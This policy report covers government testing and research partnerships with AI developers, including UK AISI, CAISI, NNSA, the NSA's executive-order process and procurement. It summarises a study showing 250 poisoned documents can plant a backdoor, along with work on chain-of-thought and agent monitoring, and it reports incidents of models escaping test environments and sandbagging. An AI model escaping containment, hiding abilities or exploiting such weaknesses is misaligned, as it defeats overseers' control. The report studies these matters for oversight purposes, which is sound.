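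The two institutes used to publish some results themselves. In December 2024 they released a joint report on OpenAI's o1 model, which solved 45 per cent of the 40 public cybersecurity exercises that the American testers gave it. The best earlier model in the comparison solved 35 per cent. Readers could therefore see roughly how much better o1 was at hacking.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. That is about two a month since the first memoranda, a respectable pace for such a small office. But the count doesn't measure how thorough the tests were or whether they changed any release. CAISI did publish detailed findings about models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, but anyone can download those models, so testing them requires neither a memorandum nor the developer's consent.

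### Joint research

Memoranda also cover research beyond any one company's next product. The most informative example is a study of data poisoning that Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, published in October 2025. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where anyone can post. An attacker might plant documents there that give a model a backdoor, so that it misbehaves whenever a certain phrase appears in its input.

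Alexandra Souly of UK AISI and her colleagues tested whether an attacker needs to control a certain share of a model's training text, as many researchers had assumed. If so, bigger models would be safer, because they learn from more text. The team trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried halving and doubling the amount of clean text. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, or 72 in all. The backdoor was deliberately harmless and only made the model produce gibberish.

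Poisoning a model with 100 documents did not work reliably, but 250 were enough at every model size. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of its training text. If success had depended on the poisoned share of the text, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 for the largest.

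The result may not hold for frontier models, which are far larger than any in the study, or for more complicated behaviour such as writing insecure code. An attacker must also get the documents into a developer's training text. Even so, developers now have a reason to look for small numbers of bad documents instead of relying on the size of their collections to dilute them.

It is encouraging that a developer put its name to a finding that reflects badly on how its industry collects data. But the whole industry shares the weakness, and the researchers had trained small models for the study, so the paper did not single out Claude. Only a joint paper about a serious fault in one partner's own product would test whether these partnerships can publish bad news.

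UK AISI's published research with Google DeepMind has been more theoretical. Isaac and Larter gave the example of *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 paper whose many authors also included researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper argued that the reasoning a model writes out gives developers a valuable chance to catch it planning something harmful. Developers could lose that chance if they trained models in ways that made the written reasoning less honest, so the paper asked them to measure this effect and take it into account.

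In December 2025 David Lindner of Google DeepMind, Charlie Griffin of UK AISI and colleagues from both organisations published an analysis of how to monitor AI agents that people do not fully trust. A monitor can check every action before it happens, which is safe but slow, or review actions afterwards, by which time the agent may have done damage. Reviewing actions afterwards might be acceptable for an agent that edits a draft report, because someone can restore the old version, but it would be a poor choice for one that sends payments.

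These papers are useful to any developer, but neither depended on experiments with a private model. The research memorandum will add most if it leads to studies that UK AISI could not have done without Google DeepMind's private models. The government could count these studies before it renews the partnership in 2028.

### Political pressure on the testers

The testing agreements have been fairly durable on the companies' side, and most of the disruption has come from governments. OpenAI and Anthropic signed under President Biden and were still working with CAISI under President Trump, after the agreements were renegotiated and the centre was renamed.

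In June 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was restricting CAISI, and reports followed that officials had told it to stop publishing its findings. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter to two senior White House officials on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He accepted that the National Security Agency should help to protect the country from dangerous models, a role that an executive order had just expanded, but he wanted CAISI to publish as much as possible because other researchers build on its work. He added that CAISI had used its reports to warn American businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

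Members of Congress were asking about the missing reports by August, and OpenAI had urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News. A developer has reason to support its own examiner, because it gains little from passing a test that nobody has heard of or trusts. The pressure had little visible effect. In the same month, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. It had not released the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

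The administration also interfered with British testing. It asked developers including OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI before release, then reversed itself, according to a Telegraph article of 11 October summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Britain could not have sued a developer for complying with the request, because any promise it broke would have been non-binding. Even Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, entered into its memorandum with the British government through Google LLC of California.

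A binding contract would have given a developer a polite reason to refuse the request, but it probably would not have protected British access from a formal order, since the United States had already shown that year that it could impose export controls on AI models. A lasting ban would also have hurt Americans, because UK AISI was finding flaws in models that millions of them use.

CAISI came under closer White House control. The Information, as summarised by Reuters, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials in about April to help manage it, and that by October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI staff to the White House. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press about the informal reporting arrangement. The director of NIST was running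 both NIST and CAISI at the time.

There is a good argument for putting testers near the people who decide what to do about a dangerous model, because a warning about a cyberattack should not have to wait for two departments to arrange a meeting. But the critics reasonably fear that this closeness will soften findings, and it would also let an official make a report harsher on a company that has annoyed the president. The ban on publishing makes this worse, because outsiders cannot compare what the testers found with what the government did.

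No memorandum with a developer can solve this, since the developer does not control the government. Congress could help by requiring CAISI to publish a summary of each evaluation, with secrets left out, within a fixed time. UK AISI might need a similar rule one day, because it is part of a ministry and can publish only if ministers are willing to let it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page agreement on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord followed several incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had got out of their test environments and, in some cases, into other organisations' computers.

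Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have a separate internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor is to assess both. An independent committee of the company's board will oversee everyone involved and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord relies on auditors whom the companies choose, while the testing memoranda rely on government scientists. Auditors could check things that a model test does not cover, such as whether anyone reads a monitoring system's alerts. But they will depend on the companies for their fees, and they report to the companies' boards. Government testers would be a useful check on them.

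The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. By early November the administration had not explained how it would check whether the companies were keeping their promises, according to ABC News.

Even so, on 9 October the president's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents. It later gave them until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in Transformer. It is unclear what would happen to a developer that missed the deadline, but one that sells to the government and needs its permission to export models would have good reason to meet it.

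### The case for voluntary access

Speed is the main advantage of voluntary agreements. CAISI signed its first two within a year of the government announcing the office, and could later revise them without a vote in Congress. Legislation is slower, even when politicians are in a hurry. Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft AI bill in June 2026 and introduced part of it seven weeks later. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on LessWrong, described this as fast for Congress on any subject. The bill had still not become law by December.

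Flexibility matters because the science of testing is young. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviewed OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules and found that the most important requirements, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, relied on methods that do not yet exist. A law that requires a test before anyone knows how to do it may create a lot of paperwork without improving safety much. Under a memorandum, testers can quickly replace a bad method.

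Companies may also share more with a partner than with an inspector. OpenAI let UK AISI see unfinished safeguards, and developers give CAISI models with their protections removed. If CAISI could fine developers for what it found, their lawyers might insist on supplying only what the law required. American aviation deals with this problem by giving research and enforcement to separate agencies. Pilots can report safety mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them, while the Federal Aviation Administration enforces the rules.

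### The case for compulsion

Careful developers will join a voluntary testing system, but careless ones can stay out or agree to test only the models they expect to do well. Meta, for example, signed the White House accord but was not among the five companies whose testing agreements NIST had announced by May 2026. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that legislation should require every AI company to accept independent monitors. He compared relying on the companies' goodwill with Congress's failure to regulate social media.

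Rep. Sara Jacobs, another California Democrat, made a similar case in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). "No industry gets to police itself," she said, noting that companies were writing their own rules while their models broke out of test environments. Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah, wanted an outside body to check developers' work before they widely deployed powerful systems.

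Competition strengthens their argument. If testing takes three weeks and a rival is about to release a similar model, a developer that waits for the results may lose customers to one that does not. A legal duty to wait would delay every developer by the same three weeks. It would also stop a company from threatening to end its cooperation because it disliked a report.

Compulsory testing would do less to solve the political problems of 2026. An American law could not guarantee access for British testers, and it would not make CAISI independent. Politicians and companies would be even more tempted to influence an office that could block a product.

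### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three main proposals by early December 2026, and none had become law. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
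| Sponsors | Reps. Jacobs, Maloy and Don Beyer | Sen. Schiff | Rep. Trahan |
| Stage | Discussion draft | Announced on 3 December | Revision of a July bill |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Condition for release | Meets government safety standards | Government approval | No binding federal safety standards |

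The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. It began as part of the 269-page draft of June 2026, which would have established CAISI in law and, for three years, overridden state laws on AI model development, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The version introduced on 23 July, with sponsors from both parties, would have set national rules on audits, incident reports and the assessment of catastrophic risks, with duties that depended on a developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined, would leave stronger state laws in place, as would the other two bills.

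The MONITOR Act, launched on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require a licence for each advanced model. Hashim and colleagues thought this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing. If they are right, pre-release testing in the United States had become less than fully voluntary. A published licensing rule might then suit developers better than informal pressure, because they could read the rule and challenge decisions in court.

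The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, as government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before their release. A developer may use a new model for months to write software and run experiments before selling it, and an agreement about public release may not cover that period. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and let CAISI require limits on how fast a developer's models improve.

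The bill's weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, these delayed measures would begin in July 2028, and CAISI would need its present agreements until then.

CAISI might need the memoranda for longer under the MONITOR or FRONTIER Acts. These would give routine testing to independent organisations, so CAISI's own scientists could still depend on a developer's goodwill to examine a model. Joint research would remain voluntary under any of the three bills, and a law cannot easily make a company's engineers suggest better experiments, even if it can make the company hand over a model.

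## Government laboratories and classified knowledge

A developer cannot buy all the expertise required to test whether its model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, because much of the knowledge needed to judge the model's answers is classified. In the United States, this knowledge belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, and to the national laboratories that design them.

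Without classified knowledge, even a university physicist may not notice that an AI model's alarming answer contains a mistake that would stop the weapon from working, or that an answer that looks unremarkable solves a problem that has delayed a real weapons programme for years.

The developer could also get into legal trouble by trying to find out. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design can be secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has never seen a government document. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* gives the example of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. It might do the same with text written by a language model, though the law's limits are uncertain. In 1979 the government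 sued a magazine over an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before a higher court could rule.

Testers therefore need security clearances, which a company cannot give its own staff, and computers that the government has approved for secret work. In June, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system, built with Amazon Web Services, for information about nuclear weapons up to the Secret level. It was the first cloud approved to handle such information across the whole agency. Amazon could supply the technology, but nobody could use it for this purpose without NNSA's permission.

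### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic and NNSA started working together in April 2024. NNSA's experts tried to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet and then the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic used its existing partnership with AWS to put the model in a top secret computing environment. Anthropic believed no developer had done this with a frontier model before.

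After a year of these attacks, NNSA had a good idea of what a worrying conversation looked like, but it could not simply hand over its findings. Instead, its staff wrote a list of warning signs that separate a conversation about making a weapon from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They kept the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic's team without revealing how to build a bomb. Anthropic then used it to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories, as a spam filter does.

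Anthropic also had confidential information, its customers' conversations, which it did not want to give to a national security agency. It instead used example questions from NNSA to generate more than 300 artificial ones, some harmful and some harmless, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose experts checked each label for accuracy. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process.

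In the test that Anthropic reported in August 2025, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful questions and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct.

These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test questions were harmful. Every mistake was a harmful question that the classifier missed, so 5.2 per cent of the harmful questions must equal 3.8 per cent of the whole set. In a set of 300, about 220 questions would be harmful and about 80 harmless, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the harmful ones. A perfect score on the 80 harmless questions is encouraging but does not prove that false alarms are rare, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 3 per cent of harmless questions would still have about a 9 per cent chance of getting all 80 right.

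Even a low rate of false alarms matters, because almost everyone who asks an AI model about nuclear subjects has an innocent reason. Suppose 100,000 people ask such questions and ten of them want to build a weapon. The classifier would probably catch nine or all ten. If it also flagged 1 per cent of the others, Anthropic would have about 1,000 innocent conversations to sort through.

The classifier did raise false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a share of real conversations with Claude. Events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier flagged some people who were only discussing them. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged some of Anthropic's own testers, who were trying to misuse Claude and did not know the classifier was running. This is better evidence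 than the artificial test, since the testers had not written their questions with the classifier in mind. But neither result shows how many dangerous conversations it missed.

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a background in nuclear safety and considers the project security theatre. She argued that a model is only as good as its training data, so a classifier is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Her argument is weaker if public information is enough to do harm, as Phillips's design suggests. A model could also help by correcting a user's calculations or explaining a difficult textbook. Results showing how much Claude helped NNSA's experts before the classifier existed would best settle the question, but they are not public.

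Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar classifiers with NNSA. This matters because a person Claude refuses to help can try another company's model. Classifiers would do little for models with freely downloadable weights, since users can run those models without them.

The project is a strong case of additionality because Anthropic could have built a classifier by itself, but could not have hired anyone with full knowledge of the relevant classified information who could lawfully tell it whether the labels were right.

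### Science and safety at the Energy Department

Most of the Energy Department's work with AI companies is about using AI to speed up scientific discovery, rather than AI safety research. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission for this purpose in November 2025, and the following month the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

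Anthropic proposed giving Claude access to fifty years of the department's research so that it could suggest new experiments and find patterns that people had missed in old data. The company also offered support from its engineers. It listed the nuclear classifier among its past projects with the department and described the further arrangements as possibilities.

The sums are large by the standards of AI safety. *Prometheus project selected for federal support* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reported that the government chose nearly 300 projects for funding. The largest, led by Idaho National Laboratory, will receive $60 million over three years to speed up nuclear power construction, or $20 million a year, twice CAISI's appropriation. Los Alamos and Sandia, two of the nuclear weapons laboratories, lead 13 projects on subjects such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, according to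 Horwath's *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* (2026). In June NNSA (2026) announced an experimental flight test vehicle that it had developed quickly and cheaply with the help of AI. By December the department was using AI agents across its laboratories and working towards a wider network of them, according to Dille's *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research* (2026).

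These projects use AI to study other subjects, so they are not AI safety research, though they may produce excellent science. OpenAI has worked with Los Alamos on both kinds of research. In 2024 the two announced a study that was primarily about a model's risks. It would test whether the model could help people carry out biology tasks in a real laboratory, and so whether it might also help an amateur make something dangerous. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on a Los Alamos supercomputer, mainly for the laboratories' scientists to use in their research.

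Scientific partnerships can make safety research easier, because once a developer has staff with security clearances and an approved way to run its model on a classified network, testers can use the same arrangements. The partnerships also create the same conflict of interest as Google's product deals with the British government. The Energy Department could reduce this conflict by giving the testing to people who do not work on the scientific projects.

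### Executive Order 14409

Testing AI models for nuclear risks grew out of a government partnership with one company. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order to create a general system for dealing with another danger, AI models that are very good at hacking (Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). He gave officials 60 days to design secret tests of hacking ability and a voluntary arrangement for developers to submit their models.

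The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's secret networks, has the central role. The process has four stages:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on needs special handling.
2. The NSA's director uses the secret tests to decide whether the model is a "covered frontier model", after consulting the White House and other agencies.
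3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected outsiders, called trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They might include companies that run power grids or banks, which could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get the same help.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the government may have the model for longer before the public can use it. A rejected draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Thirty days is long enough to run existing tests, but not for work like the attacks that led to the nuclear classifier, which took a year.

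The order expressly rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the system could miss dangerous models if major developers stayed out, the government defined covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short. The order provides no new money, so it is unclear how agencies will pay for some of the work.

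Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, noted that the White House finished its testing framework a few weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies. A test of hacking ability can show that a model is capable of such a break-in, but not whether it would try one without being asked, which is a question for alignment research.

The public knows very little about how the system works. The tests and thresholds are secret, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The framework is not classified, but the White House did not publish it, even though OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. In late August, the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). By contrast, the public knows which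 five companies signed agreements with CAISI.

### Outside assessors for the NSA

The NSA helps set the threshold for covered models and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a proposal by Mingyan Liu, argues that this leaves nobody outside the agency with the expertise to catch its mistakes. The NSA has another conflict of interest because it breaks into foreign computer systems and so has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking.

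Liu suggested that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres, which are privately run but work for a government sponsor, as independent assessors. She named four with experience of AI and cybersecurity: one at MITRE, one at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Agencies would still make the final decision. The US government already uses a similar system for cloud computing, in which assessors check a service before agencies approve it.

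FFRDCs are attractive mainly because, unlike the auditors in the White House accord, they do not need developers' money. An FFRDC's agreement with its sponsor restricts outside work, and federal purchasing rules require it to have no organisational conflicts of interest. In return, the government can show it sensitive and commercially confidential information that most contractors never see.

These restrictions protect an assessor from pressure by developers much better than from pressure by the government. The centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses works for the NSA, so it would be an awkward choice to check the NSA's decisions. The other three would be better choices because their sponsors are elsewhere in the Defense Department, though the NSA is part of that department too. The restrictions also vary among FFRDCs. The Energy Department's laboratories are FFRDCs, but they can sign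 CRADAs with companies, and many are working with AI developers on the Genesis Mission.

An assessor that took ten days would use up a third of the government's 30-day window, and would leave the NSA only four days under the 14-day limit that some in industry wanted. Liu considers the delay manageable because the four centres already have contracts, secure buildings and qualified staff. The assessors could save more time by checking the NSA's tests and thresholds between releases. They would then need to examine only a sample of the decisions about individual models, and could do much of that after the decisions had been made.

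The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposed a new FFRDC for AI at the Commerce Department. The centre would give the department, which houses CAISI, a permanent technical staff outside the civil service, but setting it up would take longer than using an existing centre.

Liu also wants NIST to publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Early access to a powerful model is valuable, and a bank or hospital that does not get it currently cannot tell whether it failed to meet reasonable criteria or lacked political connections. NIST could publish the criteria without revealing anything about the secret tests.

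### The price of secrecy

NNSA would not have helped with the nuclear classifier if it had been required to publish everything it contributed. But the secrecy prevents outsiders from repeating the work, which is how scientists normally find mistakes.

NNSA's knowledge shaped both the classifier and its test. If the agency's experts had overlooked one route to a weapon, both would probably have the same gap, and the detection rate would still be 94.8 per cent. An independent scientist might have found the gap by trying different questions.

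The government may delay harmless models if the NSA's threshold is too low, or overlook dangerous ones if it is too high. A developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model would struggle to argue its case in public because the evidence is secret.

Other people with clearances can do some of the checking. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons by explosion in 1992, so Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the two laboratories that design its warheads, review each other's assessments of whether the weapons still work. The same approach would suit AI. One laboratory could write the warning signs, and the other could write the test questions without seeing those signs. They could then publish the error rate and keep the questions secret.

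Congress could also ask for a confidential account of the NSA's tests, which the executive order does not require officials to provide. Some facts need not be secret, such as how many models the NSA has examined, how long the tests took and how often a developer made changes as a result.

How long information stays classified should depend on the subject. The design of a nuclear weapon can remain dangerous for decades, but a test of hacking ability goes out of date much sooner, as models improve and companies fix the weaknesses in their software. The NSA could release many of its old tests after a year or two, once it had replaced them, so that outside researchers could judge how good they were.

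Anthropic was fairly open about the classifier by comparison, and the White House could have described its framework in as much detail without revealing any test questions.

### Helping developers to protect their models

A developer that tests its model thoroughly can still lose control of it if foreign spies steal the weights, because they can then remove the safeguards. Companies can pay for guards, engineers and secure computers, but they lack the government's intelligence about who is planning to attack them.

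Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, drew on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other organisations. They concluded that hostile states pose a threat no AI company can deal with alone. They proposed that governments share secret intelligence about threats with developers, adapt staff vetting for people who work with sensitive AI, and invest in protections that companies cannot justify commercially. Sharing information about threats and incidents ranked second in importance, and partnerships to invest in security ranked sixth.

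Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and governments and could profit from some of the recommendations. The paper discloses this, and RAND, the research organisation where several other authors work, had reviewers look specifically for bias. The ranking is still best read as informed opinion, because it comes from a small group and some of its members have a commercial interest.

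The argument for spending public money to protect some of the world's richest companies is that the theft of a model could hurt many people besides its owner. If a theft would cost the developer $1 billion in lost business but cause $10 billion of damage to everyone else, the developer has a commercial reason to guard only against its own loss. The government could pay for the extra protection or make the company pay by setting a minimum standard. Intelligence and vetting are a better use of public effort, because a developer cannot get them anywhere else.

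Some of this is already US policy. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that calls for closer partnerships with AI companies and directs agencies to guard frontier models and data centres against foreign adversaries, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The Congressional Research Service noted that the help could include technical support and joint testing and research.

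A government could ask developers for information in return for its help. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) suggested that developers might tell governments about the models they use only inside the company, in exchange for better security and access to energy. This would suit a developer with plenty of money, because it would receive protection that it cannot buy. Officials would also learn about the most capable models months before any release.

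The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems could attract attackers. Officials with security clearances could instead examine a model at the developer's site, which would avoid creating a second copy for someone to steal.

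## Procurement and other ways of buying research

Governments use procurement to support AI safety in two ways. They can buy safety research, such as a set of tests for dangerous abilities, from anyone able to do it. They can also buy AI products and make safety work a condition of the sale. This gives them some influence over the developer, depending on how much it wants the sale.

### Europe's tender for safety tests

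Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate general-purpose AI models to check that developers are complying with the law or to investigate serious risks. The Commission can also tell a developer to reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability, according to its notice *Artificial Intelligence Act*, which invites bids for technical help with this work.

The AI Office advertised the contracts in 2025. They were worth €9.08 million in total, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, and the office divided them into six lots. Five cover particular risks:

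- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (up to €1.8 million)
- cyberattacks (up to €2 million)
- loss of human control over AI (up to €1.8 million)
- harmful manipulation of people
- sociotechnical risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI.

The sixth lot is for software that testers can use to evaluate AI agents.

Each contractor for a particular risk first holds workshops with the AI Office to work out how the harm might happen and how capable a model would have to be to cause it, then builds tests based on the answers. The new tests are private to the Commission, according to AuftragSelect's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a German database's copy of the notice. This prevents developers from training their models on the questions, but also means other scientists cannot check the tests.

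FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, leads the group that won the weapons lot. It will supply benchmarks, descriptions of possible threats and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. Its partners include SaferAI, GovAI and SecureBio. This was SecureBio's second major government contract for biological tests, after one from CAISI (SecureBio, 2026).

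SecureBio also has a grant from the AI Safety Fund, which got much of its money from developers. So few people specialise in this subject that regulators and developers often pay the same ones. The Commission could limit the conflict of interest by asking contractors to disclose their other clients and by barring anyone who works for a developer from assessing that developer's models. It could also ask CAISI what SecureBio has already built, since two governments that keep their tests private may both be paying for similar work.

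Britain has bought safety research on a smaller scale. It paid about £64,000 for an outside review of UK AISI's risk assessment methods, according to Find Tender's *Commissioned Review of AISI’s Risk Assessment Methodologies*. It also awarded Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, a £720,000 contract to deliver the 2025/2026 International AI Safety Report, according to Stotles' procurement listing *International Resource*. In *International Resource* (2025), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology asked for an organisation that could find and recruit the experts needed to deliver the report. The government could specify this work in advance without telling the experts what to conclude.

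### Why research is hard to specify

A procurement contract has to define what the supplier will deliver, or neither side can tell whether the supplier should be paid. This is easy for a report with a deadline, and fairly easy for a set of 500 test questions in an agreed format. It is much harder when nobody knows whether what the government wants is possible.

Suppose CAISI wants to buy a tool that catches 90 per cent of sandbagging and raises false alarms on at most 5 per cent of honest models. A careful research team might not bid, or might ask a high price to cover the risk of failure. A less careful team could promise the result for less and win the contract. It might then build a tool that meets the target on the models in CAISI's acceptance test but fails on the next generation.

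The team might also discover halfway through that models hide their intentions more often than their abilities. A university with a grant could follow this up, but a contractor would have to renegotiate the contract or keep working on the less important problem.

Governments have ways around this. US agencies often pay research contractors for their time and costs rather than for a finished product, which moves the risk of failure to the taxpayer and makes the contract more like a closely supervised grant. Agencies can also buy research in stages. The European tender partly does this, because workshop participants decide what the tests should measure before anyone builds them.

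### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

A prize lets a government specify the result it wants and leave the method to the competitors. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to encourage teams to build AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. It was the largest competition of its kind, according to *SoK* (2026), an analysis of its design and results.

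The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, so they knew the right answers. They scored the teams with a published algorithm and offered $29.5 million in total (DARPA, 2024). The top three teams in the final won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. DARPA had already given $2 million to each of the seven finalists, and $7 million to small companies so they could afford to enter.

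| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 | 54 |
| Planted flaws repaired | 15 | 43 |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

DARPA has published two success rates for the final. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counted 70 planted flaws, of which the teams found 77 per cent. Its written results gave 86 per cent, which matches 54 flaws divided by the 63 challenges that ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* reported. The lower rate is the better measure of how many flaws the systems missed. The semifinal rate of 37 per cent also seems to be based on the number of challenges, and both rates for the final are much higher.

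The teams took an average of 45 minutes to repair a flaw. They spent $359,000 on computing and AI models in the final, or about $152 for each successful task. That is very cheap, but it excludes the prize money. DARPA's main purchase was the seven finalists' systems, which teams had to agree to release as open source to accept a prize. The prizes totalled $29.5 million, or about $4.2 million per system, before the cost of running the competition.

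Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave technical support and $350,000 in credits for using their models, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025). The combined $1.05 million was small compared with the prize fund, but it let teams experiment with leading models for months. The public scoring rules gave the companies little opportunity to influence who won.

Planted flaws might be easier to find than real ones, so DARPA offered the finalists another $1.4 million to use their systems on important software. By March 2026, the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Even if DARPA paid the whole bonus, it spent only about $17,000 per flaw. Some of this progress would have happened anyway, because Google was developing a similar tool. The competition's clearest contribution was a set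 of systems that anyone can use.

The organisers of a prize for detecting sandbagging could copy part of this design by training some models to hide an ability and asking teams to identify them. But a method that works on these models might miss one that has learned to sandbag by itself. The organisers also could not easily repeat DARPA's check on real software. A programmer can usually confirm a software flaw by running the program, but nobody has an equally simple way to confirm that a commercial model is hiding an ability. Prizes are better suited to tasks where everyone can agree on what counts as success, such as getting past a safeguard.

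### The Pentagon's agreements with four developers

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The stated aim was to speed up the military's adoption of advanced AI (CDAO, 2025). The agreements were two-year deals for prototypes, according to *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025). Any safety research would therefore be a by-product of making the prototypes work reliably.

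The $200 million was the most the Pentagon could spend under each agreement. It committed just under $2 million when it signed OpenAI's.

OpenAI and Anthropic both received their awards as other transactions, which avoid most purchasing rules. Congress lets the Pentagon use them for prototypes if the project meets at least one of four conditions:

- a "nontraditional" defence contractor or a non-profit research institution plays a significant part
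- all the significant participants outside government are small businesses or nontraditional contractors
- the participants outside government pay at least one-third of the cost
- a senior official finds that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement.

Under the cost-sharing condition, a developer would have to put in $100 million for the Pentagon to spend $200 million. But the condition does not apply to nontraditional contractors, which are roughly companies that have not recently held a contract subject to the government's full cost-accounting rules. Most frontier developers probably qualify and so would not have to share the cost, even though some are among the richest companies in the world.

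The Pentagon can ask AI developers to share the cost of research. Under the law on "other transactions" for research, which is separate from the one for prototypes, the developer should contribute at least half the cost where practicable. It could provide its share as computing time and access to unreleased models.

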